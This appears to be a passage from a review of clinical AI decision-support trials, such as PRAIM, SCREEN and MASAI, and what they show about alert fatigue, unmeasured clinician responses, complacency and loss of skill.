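Trials often record whether clinicians respond to alerts, but response rates are a poor substitute for patient outcomes. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 52% of the safety net's prompts, which would look like alert fatigue in a report that covered only overrides, but the prompts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. In SCREEN, nurses and doctors acknowledged the alert for nearly three quarters of the patients who triggered one, but the alerts' effect on deaths is still uncertain.

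Outcome trials rarely test for fatigue directly. Wilson and colleagues came close when they checked whether the 2023 kidney alert worked less well for doctors who had already seen many of these alerts. They found no sign that it did, or that its effect declined the longer it ran. They were checking whether doctors applied what they had learned from the alerts to patients in the usual care group, but fatigue would also have weakened the effect. The test does not rule out a modest decline, or fatigue that doctors already had from other alerts.

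Some studies do not record how staff respond to alerts. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a study of Korean hospitals, did not directly measure whether staff acknowledged or followed the alerts. Without that information, if a system does not help patients, the hospital cannot tell whether the alerts were wrong, staff ignored them or the treatment did not work.

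The effect of complacency is even harder to isolate. MASAI's interval cancers include those that radiologists overlooked because the software had not marked them, so its results put a limit on how much harm such errors could have done overall. The trial cannot show how many of these errors there were, because better detection of marked cancers could have offset them. Neither MASAI nor PRAIM tested whether using the software made radiologists worse at reading without it, the kind of skill loss that the Polish colonoscopy study suggested. The PRAIM paper notes that its data come from an early stage, when radiologists were still learning to use the AI, and that their behaviour may change as they become familiar with it.
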